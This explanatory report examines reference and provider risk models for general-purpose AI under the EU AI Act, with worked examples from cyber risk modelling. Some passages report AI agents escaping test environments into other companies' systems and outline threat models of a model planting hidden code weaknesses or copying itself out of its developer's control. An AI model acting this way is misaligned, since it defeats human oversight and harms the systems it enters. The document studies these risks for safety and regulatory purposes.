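# Shared reference risk models and providers' own risk models for general-purpose AI

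## What a risk model is and what EU rules require

A risk model is a structured account of how a hazard leads to harm, with estimates of how likely and how severe the harm would be. Nuclear engineers, airlines, banks and insurers have built risk models for decades. AI companies have begun to build them for general-purpose AI models, the versatile systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The harms at issue are large, such as an engineered pandemic or a wave of cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids.

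The EU AI Act requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and place them on the EU market ("providers") to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to models of that class. A Code of Practice under the Act calls for each provider to model those risks itself. Meanwhile, the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers, is paying contractors to build risk models for its own use. The same hazard can therefore have a provider risk model inside each company and a reference risk model that another body keeps for use across companies. How much of the work a reference risk model could take over, and with what drawbacks, depends on what goes into a risk model and how much the rules leave open.

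### Scenarios and estimates

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide risk modelling into scenario building, which traces the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which assigns that path a likelihood and a severity. The researchers, most of whom work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, want the two tightly joined. A comprehensive picture of the risk requires a scenario, and deciding whether a safeguard is worth adopting also requires an estimate. A risk model in which an adversary intends the harm is called a threat model.

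In its simplest quantitative form, a risk model computes one sum:

*expected annual harm = the sum, over all scenarios, of (attempts per year × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × harm per success)*

Here p₁ to pₙ are the chances that each step of the scenario succeeds. In an invented scenario, criminal gangs make 200 attempts a year to extort hospitals. Of these attempts, 20% get into a hospital's network, half of those reach the patient records, and 30% of those lock the records and disrupt care. Each success does €2 million of damage, so expected harm is 200 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × €2 million, or €12 million a year. If an AI model raises the number of attempts to 300 and the chance of getting in to 30%, expected harm rises to €27 million a year, and the extra €15 million is the AI model's contribution. Analysts use "uplift" for such an increase in an actor's chance of success, or in the number of capable actors.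 For accidents, the first term counts occasions when something could go wrong, such as each time an AI agent runs unsupervised.

Each probability in the chain is conditional on the steps before it. The 50% in the example is the share of successful intruders who reach the records, not the share of all attackers who could. Suppose half of all attackers are experts who succeed at any step 90% of the time, and the other half are novices who succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is then 50% across all attackers, and multiplying three of these averages gives 12.5%. The correct probability that an attacker completes all three steps is 36.5%, because most novices fail early and nearly everyone left is an expert. Touzet and colleagues find that published work on AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies.

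An expected value also does not show how the harm is spread. A €12 billion catastrophe once in a thousand years averages €12 million a year, the same as the hospital attacks, but few regulators would treat the two alike. A careful risk model therefore gives a range of outcomes and the uncertainty about them as well as the average.

A risk model covers more than a test of what an AI model can do. A capability test might measure how many software flaws a model can exploit, and the score can help estimate one or two of the step probabilities. It does not measure how many people will try, whom they will attack or what the damage will cost. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, and criticise AI companies' public risk estimates for largely stopping at such scores. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study in the Commission's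 collection of external research, also concludes that evaluating systemic risk requires more than capability assessments.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its author starts from a conclusion and defends it, whereas a risk modeller starts from a hazard and looks for ways it could lead to harm. A safety case need not cover every serious scenario or estimate how likely any of them is, which is why Touzet and colleagues want risk models to inform safety cases, not be replaced by them.

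### Who has to comply, and who has signed

The AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to EUbusiness. Article 55 requires every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, whether or not the provider has signed the Code of Practice. The Code, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is one voluntary way to show compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose.

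The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta has not signed, as Soares (2026) noted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* shortly before enforcement began. The length of the list is a little misleading because the safety chapter concerns only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk, and many signatories are smaller firms.

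A signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that opts out of a chapter loses that benefit for the matters the chapter covers. Under the Code's own statement of objectives, however, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a technical report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, states that the Code also informs how the Commission assesses the alternative methods of non-signatories.

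### From a list of risks to a Model Report

The safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains ten commitments, divided into numbered measures. Providers do risk modelling under three of these commitments and include it in a report to the AI Office.

Under Measure 2.1, the provider lists the risks that its AI model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and works out which are systemic. The list must include four risks, whatever the provider concludes: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Under Measure 2.2, the provider must then write "appropriate" risk scenarios for each risk, but decides how many to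 write and how detailed they are. The chapter does not list any scenarios that every provider must cover.

Measure 3.3 covers risk modelling itself. The provider must build on its scenarios, take into account the information it has gathered, and use risk modelling methods that are at least "state of the art". Samwald and colleagues define systemic risk modelling as a process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. This is roughly the scenario-building half of what Touzet and colleagues mean by risk modelling. Measure 3.4 covers the other half, in which the provider estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate may be a word such as "moderate", a cell in a matrix ("unlikely" by "high impact"), or figures in percentages and euros. A signatory can therefore satisfy the wording of Measure 3.4 without computing a sum like the one for the hospitals.

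Next the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1 it defines risk tiers, which are levels of capability or risk at which it will apply stated safeguards. It must use tiers for the four specified risks but may choose a different criterion for others. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the AI model has already reached. They must be defined in terms of capabilities and may also include risk estimates, so a provider can estimate a risk and still set its threshold at a test score. It still needs a risk model, because it must justify how its tiers keep risk acceptable, and that requires some account of what a given capability would lead to in the world. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), reporting on an expert meeting about common risk tiers, favoured quantifying this link wherever possible, so that a tier shows how a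 hazardous capability relates to expected harm. The provider adds a safety margin, and under Measure 4.2 it may proceed only if the risk is acceptable by the criteria it has set.

The provider reports all this to the AI Office in a Model Report, which covers its risk assessment and safeguards for a model. Under Measure 7.3, the report includes the results of the risk modelling, the risk estimates with a justification, the assumptions about how people will use the model, and all evaluation results that bear on its systemic risks. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires, by the time the model reaches the market, or up to 15 business days later if the provider is acting in good faith and has sent an interim version. The provider must describe the results of the modelling but need not hand over the working risk model with every parameter.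 Under Measure 10.1, it keeps a record of its processes, key decisions and reasons for choosing a method, and provides that record if the AI Office asks.

Each provider chooses its own scenarios, method, units and threshold. One company might model a novice trying to make a known pathogen and rate the risk "moderate", while another models a trained team and reports a probability distribution over deaths. Both could be following the Code, but no one could tell from their reports which AI model is more dangerous. GovAI found this problem in providers' evaluations of biological risk, which differ in their methods, baselines and reporting formats, and attributed it to the "considerable discretion" that current requirements allow.

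### What "state of the art" means

The Code requires providers' methods to be "state of the art", a higher standard than "appropriate". Samwald and colleagues define "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", where "best practice" is whatever providers themselves accept as working best. A provider may use a less advanced method only if that method can conclusively rule out the risk.

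In their memo *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out that neither the Act nor the Code specifies who decides which methods count as state of the art, or how to settle competing claims. They argue that providers cannot decide this alone. If the state of the art goes beyond what providers accept, a wider circle of scholars, civil society and independent experts must validate methods, through means such as peer review or independent reproduction. They propose that a method should qualify only if providers can adopt it, its burden is proportionate to its effect, and outsiders can check the claims made for it. The AI Office, with help from a panel of independent scientists, would assess candidates and announce the result. The Future Society, a think tank that co-wrote the memo, also suggests in its 2026 summary of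 the same title a register of current methods, with restricted access to sensitive details.

The wording of the glossary supports this reading fairly well, but the reading is still a proposal, and it would give a larger role to the kinds of organisation that produced it. A harder problem is that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges evidence on how well AI risk management practices work in the real world to be still limited, so experts who try to rank risk modelling methods will have little besides rigour and transparency to judge them by. The ranking still matters a lot for reference risk models, because if the AI Office declared a particular method or set of scenarios to be the state of the art, providers would lose much of their freedom under Measure 3.3 without any change to the Code.

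### Where shared material can enter

The Code already provides for the use of information from outside the company in several places, most importantly in Measure 2.1. This measure requires a provider to take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, or initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed, such as the international network of AI safety institutes. Measure 3.3 requires the provider to take information gathered under Measure 2.1 into account when it models the risk. A reference risk model that the AI Office sent to providers could therefore inform their own risk models. But "take into account" is weaker than "adopt", so a provider that considered the reference risk model and gave reasons for departing from it would have a good argument that it had complied.

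Measure 3.1 concerns information that does not depend on any one AI model, such as incident histories, forecasts and expert interviews. Providers all need much the same information, and the measure does not require each to collect it separately. Measure 1.1 lets providers use forecasts they have produced together, but only to estimate when their models will reach the next risk tier. The recitals, the introductory clauses that guide interpretation, are broader. Recital (e) supports "collaborative efficiency", such as sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. Under recital (d), signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same matters. European harmonised standards could eventually serve a similar purpose with more legal force.

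A "safe reference model" in the Code is an AI model, not a risk model. It is an earlier model whose risks the provider has reason to consider acceptable, and which the provider knows well enough to compare a new model against. The provider may treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, raises no materially different risk scenario and shows no other sign of greater risk. The provider is then exempt from some duties, including part of the duty to give outside evaluators access.

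### What the AI Office can enforce

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce these requirements. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to AI models for evaluation, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Patašiūtė, Prakapavičius and Tihomirova (2026) report that the procedural rules the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026 cover access through programming interfaces and, where necessary, source code, as well as the appointment of independent experts. Amendments that month postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but not these powers.

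The AI Office has used its powers early but cautiously. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent those requests on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments and entered other companies' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge, as saying that her staff were still analysing the replies to the first round and that formal investigations were possible. She mentioned external testing, monitoring after release and the incidents, but not risk models. The Commission has not yet announced a decision that would show providers what it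 considers an inadequate risk model.

Under the current EU rules, each provider builds its own risk model, chooses its own threshold and reports the results to a supervisor that can question them. Alternatively, a public body or its contractors could maintain a reference risk model and judge every provider's AI models against the same scenarios and assumptions. Much of the practical interest is in combinations of the two. Touzet and colleagues sketch one in which developers do the modelling to a mandated standard, independent experts audit it, and regulators compare the results with a risk tolerance set in advance. In another possible combination, the AI Office would supply the scenarios and each provider would fill in the numbers that only it knows.

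## The parts of a risk model and which of them can be shared

A risk model for AI misuse has five parts. It starts with a list of scenarios. Each scenario has a causal structure, meaning the steps that lead to harm and how they depend on one another. Some parameters describe the world as it would be without the AI model: how many attackers there are, how well their targets defend themselves and how much damage an attack does. Other parameters describe uplift, meaning how much the AI model changes those figures. Finally, a threshold sets how much risk is acceptable. Different people hold the evidence for each part, and the evidence goes out of date at different speeds, so some parts are much easier to share than others.

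| Part | Who has the evidence | How fast it changes | What sharing requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of scenarios | Security agencies, threat-intelligence firms and specialists; providers see misuse of their own models | When a new kind of attack appears | Agreed rules for choosing scenarios |
| Causal structure | Specialists in each type of harm | Slowly, as attackers and defenders change tactics | A common vocabulary for the steps |
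| Parameters without the AI model | Police, security firms, government agencies and victims | From year to year | Pooled incident data and common definitions |
| Uplift | Providers, and outside evaluators with access to the AI model | With each major release | A common way to turn test scores into probabilities, and access to the scores |
| Threshold | Nobody, because it is a value judgement | Rarely | A body with the authority to set it |

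SaferAI's cyber risk models show how the first four parts fit together. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps: choose the scenarios, build a causal structure for each, estimate the risk without AI, pick test results that can indicate an AI model's capability, estimate how capability changes each parameter, and combine the estimates in a simulation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack. The team hopes the method will work for all four risks the Code specifies, but has tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

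### Choosing the scenarios

Murray and colleagues describe each cyberattack by its actor, target and method. For actors, they use a scale from the research organisation RAND that runs from OC1 (hobbyists) to OC5 (the most capable states). For targets, they use the American and British governments' lists of critical infrastructure sectors. These short lists yield 560 combinations, so most of the work is discarding them. With help from four cybersecurity experts, the team kept attacks that have been common. It dropped unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates and any attack for which it expected AI to make little difference.

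Nine scenarios remained: phishing by hobbyists; data theft, and the sale of stolen logins, both by somewhat more capable criminals; denial-of-service attacks; ransomware against small firms and against large ones; sabotage of small infrastructure sites and of large ones; and espionage by a leading state. The pairs of small and large targets are meant to test whether AI lets attackers take on bigger victims. All nine scenarios measure harm in US dollars, although an attack on infrastructure can also kill people.

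The team kept only scenarios in which it expected uplift, so it would mostly find uplift, and the results can't be used to estimate what share of cybercrime AI makes worse. The list also favours kinds of attack that have happened before. Murray and colleagues think this is reasonable for a forecast of the next 12 months, in which novel attacks are probably a small part of the risk. A regulator worried about catastrophes has less reason to accept it, because a catastrophe may well come from a new kind of attack.

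Any finite list also leaves some risk out. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, where participants thought many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on total risk. A lower bound can help a company rank its safeguards, but it cannot show that total risk is below a limit.

A public body could share a list of scenarios without needing any confidential data from providers. Agreeing on the rules for choosing the scenarios is harder, since another team could apply SaferAI's criteria in good faith and choose a different set of nine. A common list would at least stop a company from leaving out a scenario that reflects badly on its AI model.

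### A shared vocabulary for attacks

Murray and colleagues break an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that the American non-profit MITRE compiles from real incidents. The catalogue has 14 "tactics", which are objectives such as getting into a network ("Initial Access"), moving between its machines ("Lateral Movement") and getting data out ("Exfiltration"), and lists specific techniques for achieving each one. For each scenario, the team keeps only the tactics whose failure would stop the attack. The attacker must succeed at all of them, so the team multiplies the probabilities of success.

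When a tactic involves several techniques, the rule for combining their chances of success depends on how many the attacker needs and how many they can try. If one technique works 40% of the time and another works 50% of the time, independently of the first, an attacker who needs both succeeds 20% of the time. An attacker who needs only one and can try both succeeds 70% of the time, because both fail only 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5). If the attacker can try only one, perhaps because a failed attempt would alert the victim, the chance of success is 40% or 50%, depending on which they choose.

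This simplifies how hacking works. Real intruders may partly succeed, or use the same tactic several times in one attack, and the experts have to account for all of this in a single probability per tactic. The team could have divided the steps more finely, which would make each question easier to answer, but that takes more work and can leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a broader judgement.

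ATT&CK is especially useful as a shared catalogue because it defines the steps of an attack, so teams working separately can each estimate the chance of a step such as Lateral Movement and know that they mean the same thing. The catalogue doesn't contain the probabilities themselves. Test designers can also use it to check which steps of an attack their tests cover.

According to Jackson and colleagues, no equivalent exists for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for harmful manipulation or for loss of control. This is probably because defenders have more experience with cyberattacks, which they see every day and can record. Biological attacks are rare, and a detailed public catalogue of methods would itself be dangerous. In a campaign to manipulate a population, it may be unclear when a step has succeeded. Loss of control has almost no history to catalogue. Without a shared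 vocabulary, one team might treat "producing a pathogen" as a single step and another might split it into six, so their step probabilities would not be comparable. Anyone building a reference risk model in these areas would therefore have to write the vocabulary first.

### Estimating the world without AI

Uplift is measured against a baseline, so Murray and colleagues first estimate every parameter for a world in which attackers have no useful AI. They use figures from government agencies, police, security firms and the trade press, mostly from a two- to three-year period before criminals widely adopted AI. A specialist reviews each scenario.

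Murray and colleagues tested whether expert review catches mistakes by sending one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, though only one person was tested.

The data are poor for reasons that no modeller can fix alone. Attackers do not publish their failures, and many victims keep quiet to protect their reputations, so there are few good figures on how often attackers fail at each step. Published sources often give very different values for the same statistic. Criminals also change their methods. For example, the ransomware group Cl0p was known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' files, but now increasingly only steals them.

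The baseline does not depend on whose AI model is being assessed. If five companies each estimate the number of ransomware gangs, they will probably get five different numbers, and their AI models will appear to differ in risk when only the assumptions differ. The baseline is therefore the strongest candidate for sharing, at least for cyber risk. Sharing it requires common definitions, such as what counts as an attempt and which costs count as damage, and someone to keep the figures current.

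Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to share than its parameter values, because the values can be sensitive and may not apply elsewhere. This is a good reason to be cautious about sharing the probability of each step in a biological attack, but it applies much less to the number of ransomware gangs. The participants also pointed out that as criminals adopt AI, data on attacks carried out without it will become harder to find. Anyone who wants a record of this baseline should therefore collect it soon.

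### Turning test scores into probabilities

Nobody has measured how often a criminal gang with a given AI model gets into a hospital's network. Murray and colleagues therefore use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, as indirect evidence. They considered two dozen cyber benchmarks, rejected multiple-choice tests as unrealistic, and chose two. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, each with a record of how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

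For each parameter, the team takes about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, it asks experts a question such as "If this is the hardest task that an AI model can reliably solve, and a criminal group has full access to that model, how likely is the group to complete this step?" The answers form a curve. Experts might put the chance at 20% without AI, 25% with an AI model that can solve only the easiest task, and 45% with one that can solve the hardest. An AI model whose skill falls between these two then gets a probability between 25% and 45%. When a new AI model comes out, the team can read its probabilities off the existing curves without asking the experts again.

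The method splits uplift into a curve that everyone can share and a score that is specific to one provider's AI model. The curve describes the real-world effect a given level of skill would have, whoever built the model. A public body could maintain the curves, and providers or outside evaluators could supply the scores.

Providers would also have to supply evidence on safeguards. The SaferAI risk models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to an AI model's capabilities, since determined users can still get around the protections on even the most advanced models. Murray and colleagues suggest that, as safeguards improve, the risk be multiplied by the probability that an attacker gets past them. That probability would differ between providers, and each provider knows the most about its own safeguards.

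The weak point is the link between the test tasks and the steps of an attack. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, but the team had to use them for phishing because it had no suitable alternative. Benchmarks also stop being useful once AI models can solve every task, because the curve can't be used to distinguish between those models. The experts then have to start again with harder tasks. This part of a reference risk model would need the most upkeep.

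### Human experts and simulated ones

The curves are based on expert opinion because no dataset links benchmark scores to crime. The team collects the opinions using the IDEA protocol, in which experts make estimates alone, discuss them as a group and then estimate again. The team combines the second set of estimates. For each parameter and skill level, an expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between those two limits. Skilled forecasters lead the discussion and question the experts' reasoning.

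Getting estimates from experts is slow and expensive, and one risk model can take them up to a month of part-time work. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine covered a single scenario, ransomware against small firms, which has ten parameters. Estimating each parameter at five skill levels takes 50 estimates per expert. To save some effort, the team left out steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI.

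The experts disagreed much less about probabilities than about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the test tasks became harder. Some answers were odd. One expert's figure with AI was a third of the figure without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. A structured procedure reveals such oddities, but it cannot show that the group as a whole is right.

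For the other eight scenarios, the team used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values. The team could compare simulated and human experts on the ransomware scenario, where the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound when the parameters are multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also expressed less uncertainty and sometimes, illogically, predicted less uplift from a more capable AI model.

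Simulated experts are attractive because a set of risk models needs thousands of estimates, and few people know both AI and the relevant field. But using AI to estimate the risks of AI is circular. Jackson and colleagues worry that AI models' answers may become biased as the models become more aware that they are taking part in an assessment, and note that policymakers may trust human judgement more. For now, the tenfold gap between simulated and human experts on the one scenario where they were compared is reason enough not to base a reference risk model on simulated experts alone.

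### Simulating the uncertainty

To combine the estimates, the team fits a probability distribution to each expert's answer for each parameter. For quantities it uses the PERT distribution, which has a simple formula for the mean:

*mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6*

If the number of attackers is most likely 200 but could be anywhere from 100 to 600, the mean is 250. The mean is higher than the most likely value because the range extends further above that value than below it.

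A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each parameter from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values to get a figure for annual harm. It repeats this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, and the results form a distribution. The width of the distribution reflects how unsure the experts are about average annual harm, not how much harm varies from year to year. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates the total where rare, very large losses make up much of the risk.

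### What the nine models showed

Estimated annual losses with the best AI models of October 2025 were higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate for phishing by hobbyists rose the most. Estimates were significantly higher still for a hypothetical AI model able to solve every task in both benchmarks. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The main driver of the increases varied by scenario and could be the number of attackers, their success rate or the damage they did.

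In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large firms, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools could mislead such attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall is an artefact of the distributions' shapes. Some baseline distributions included a small chance of very large values, which pulled up the mean, and the simulated experts tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges. In the example above, cutting the highest value from 600 to 300 lowers the mean from 250 to 200, although the most likely number of attackers is still 200.

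Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The largest increase, for phishing, comes entirely from estimates from simulated experts, based on benchmarks that do not test phishing. The models also leave out any improvement in defences. They are useful at this stage because every assumption has a number attached, so a critic can say which number is wrong.

### A different structure for the same risk

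*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, by Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley (2026), starts instead with a threshold and proposes a Bayesian network that would estimate how likely AI-enabled cyber risk is to cross it. A Bayesian network consists of nodes, which are variables with several possible states, and arrows that run from causes to effects. For each node, a table gives the probability of each state under every combination of its causes' states.

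The researchers illustrate the idea with phishing. Whether an employee opens a malicious email depends, among other things, on how well AI writes and how well the firm filters its email. In an example with invented numbers, 60% of malicious emails are convincing and 70% of firms have strong filters. Employees open a convincing email 50% of the time behind a weak filter and 10% of the time behind a strong one. For unconvincing emails, the figures are 10% and 2%. Weighting the four cases by how often they occur gives a 15% chance that an employee opens a malicious email. If AI raises the share of convincing emails to 90%, the chance rises to 20%. The network can also be used to reason from effect to cause. In the original case, once an employee has opened a malicious email, the probability that it was a convincing one rises from 60% to 88%.

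The SaferAI team also represents its scenarios as Bayesian networks, so the two approaches share much of their mathematics. But a SaferAI network follows one type of attack from start to finish and gives a loss in dollars per year, while the Berkeley network would cover the wider system, with defences as separate nodes, and give the probability of a state such as "high" or "intolerable". To reduce the number of estimates needed, the SaferAI team gave up the ability to reason backwards from one step to another. So far the Berkeley researchers have built only small illustrative networks, and they found no standard way to translate test results into probabilities for the nodes.

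Larger networks can need many more probabilities. A node with ten causes, each with two possible states, needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain a loop, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

The difference in structure makes results hard to compare. One team might report that an AI model adds $40 million a year to phishing losses, and another that it brings a 30% chance of intolerable phishing risk. Nobody can tell whether these findings conflict without knowing what loss counts as intolerable, how many attacks each team assumed and how each treated email filters. Jackson and colleagues, who include members of both teams, list such comparisons among the field's unsolved problems. If the AI Office used one structure and a provider the other, they could agree on every fact about the AI model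 and still disagree about its risk. A reference risk model therefore has to specify at least a common output, and preferably the main steps.

### When parameters move together

Both approaches have to account for correlations between parameters. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Each pair of parameters may need its own correlation estimate, and five parameters form 10 pairs, while ten form 45. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models ignore these correlations.

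As in the earlier example of novice and expert attackers, multiplying averages can then give the wrong answer. If there are two equally likely futures, one with 100 attacks and a 10% success rate and the other with 300 attacks and a 30% success rate, the first brings 10 successful attacks and the second 90. The expected number is therefore 50, but multiplying the average number of attacks (200) by the average success rate (20%) gives 40.

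The SaferAI models capture some of these links. Each step's probability is conditional on success at the step before, every uplift estimate depends on a benchmark result, and each run of the simulation uses a single expert's views. But they leave out the link between the success rate and the number of attackers, though easier attacks should attract more people. Adding all 45 correlations would mean estimating 45 more uncertain numbers, which is a strong reason to keep the number of parameters small. Correlations also complicate sharing, because a provider that replaces one value in a reference risk model with its own may need to change others. The body that maintains the model should therefore state which parameters are correlated.

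### Who sets the threshold

Jackson and colleagues compared AI companies' thresholds for cyber risk and found many undefined terms, such as "meaningful" and "material", and few clear baselines. Better definitions would make the thresholds easier to apply, but would not determine how much risk is acceptable, which the researchers call a societal question rather than a statistical one. The people at risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks mostly did not choose that risk and have little influence over the companies and governments that control it.

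*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the standard risk management process, in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses the risk. This order makes it harder to choose a limit to fit the result. US aviation guidance goes further and sets the same limit for all manufacturers: failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. Setting a shared threshold for AI would not require confidential information, but it would require a body with the authority to decide for the public. Someone would also have to divide the overall limit among the scenarios, because risks that are each acceptable can add up to an unacceptable total.

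### How far anyone can check the results

An insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods. No such record exists for AI-enabled catastrophes, and risk models are meant to help prevent the events that would supply one. The absence of events is only weak evidence that they are unlikely. If the annual probability of an attack has stayed constant, 30 years without one rule out, at 95% confidence, only probabilities above about 10% a year. If AI is changing that probability, the absence of past attacks is even weaker evidence about the future risk.

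Researchers can test some parts of a risk model. In an uplift study, they give an AI model to one group of novices but not to another, and compare how well the groups do at a task. Each study tests one point on one curve. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before such studies take place, so that nobody can adjust the risk model afterwards to fit the results.

Risk models of common crimes can also be checked against the number of attacks observed. One of the SaferAI models predicts that once AI models can solve all of BountyBench, the average ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks that both encrypt and steal data. The rise should be large enough for security firms to notice, so the model needs revision if no such rise occurs. The cause of a rise would be harder to establish, because AI models and criminal tactics are changing at the same time.

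Other checks assess a risk model's internal quality. Jackson and colleagues recommend adapting seven tests of validity, including whether the model's structure matches known patterns of attack, whether it omits an important variable and whether its results agree with those of other methods. Modellers can also vary each parameter to see which conclusions still hold. If one safeguard performs better than another under every plausible set of values, a regulator can rely on that ranking even when the total risk is very uncertain. None of these tests can show that the estimate of total risk is accurate, and agreement between two risk models may come from a shared mistaken assumption.

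Validation is therefore most feasible for common cybercrimes and least feasible for the catastrophes that most concern regulators. The difficulty of validation matters more for a reference risk model than for a provider's own, because an error in a reference model affects the assessment of every AI model assessed with it. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted modellers to record each assumption, the evidence for it and their confidence in it. They also thought modellers should revise a risk model in response to new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable AI model or the discovery of a new kind of attack, rather than only on a fixed timetable.

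## How providers build and disclose their own risk models

AI companies began writing frameworks for assessing catastrophic risks before EU law required them to. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve companies that had one by late 2025. Three frameworks show how providers build their risk models: version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July; version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April; and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), still in use in August 2026.

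All three companies follow a similar process. Staff choose which risks to cover, work out how the harm could happen, define capability thresholds, test the AI model against them, decide on safeguards and publish part of the result. The thresholds serve much the same purpose as the Code's risk tiers.

### Choosing the risks

The three companies cover different risks. Anthropic sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI that automates research, and for misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning that an AI model acts in ways its developer would object to. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also covers misalignment and automated AI research, which it merged into a single domain in April, according to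 the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026).

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives the company's criteria for tracking a risk. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or irreversible. Because the risk must be measurable, a serious one can stay off the list if nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI puts several risks, including nuclear weapons and AI models that copy themselves, in a separate research category while it develops threat models and tests for them. It handles persuasion through other policies.

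Anthropic's voluntary framework has no thresholds for cyberattacks and OpenAI's has none for manipulation, so neither has thresholds for all four risks that the Code specifies. This does not put the companies in breach of the Code, because both keep separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers systemic risks under the EU AI Act and catastrophic risks under a Californian law. Anthropic published a compliance framework for the same law in December 2025. The better-known voluntary frameworks therefore give an incomplete picture of what the companies assess.

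### Writing the threat models

Anthropic has published the most detail on how it thinks harm could happen. Every three to six months it issues a Risk Report, which must describe its threat models, the evidence about each AI model's capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards, and the risk that remains. The second report, from August 2026, is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

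The misalignment part comes closest to a risk model in the full sense. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary that quotes the original at length, lists its eight pathways to catastrophe. In one, an AI model plants hidden weaknesses in code to help a later model; in another, it copies itself out of the company's control. Anthropic divides misalignment into three types: the kind it already knows about, an unknown kind that appears in many situations, and an unknown kind that appears only in particular contexts. Its calculation of the total risk has this form:

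*expected harm = the sum, over the three types, of (chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent)*

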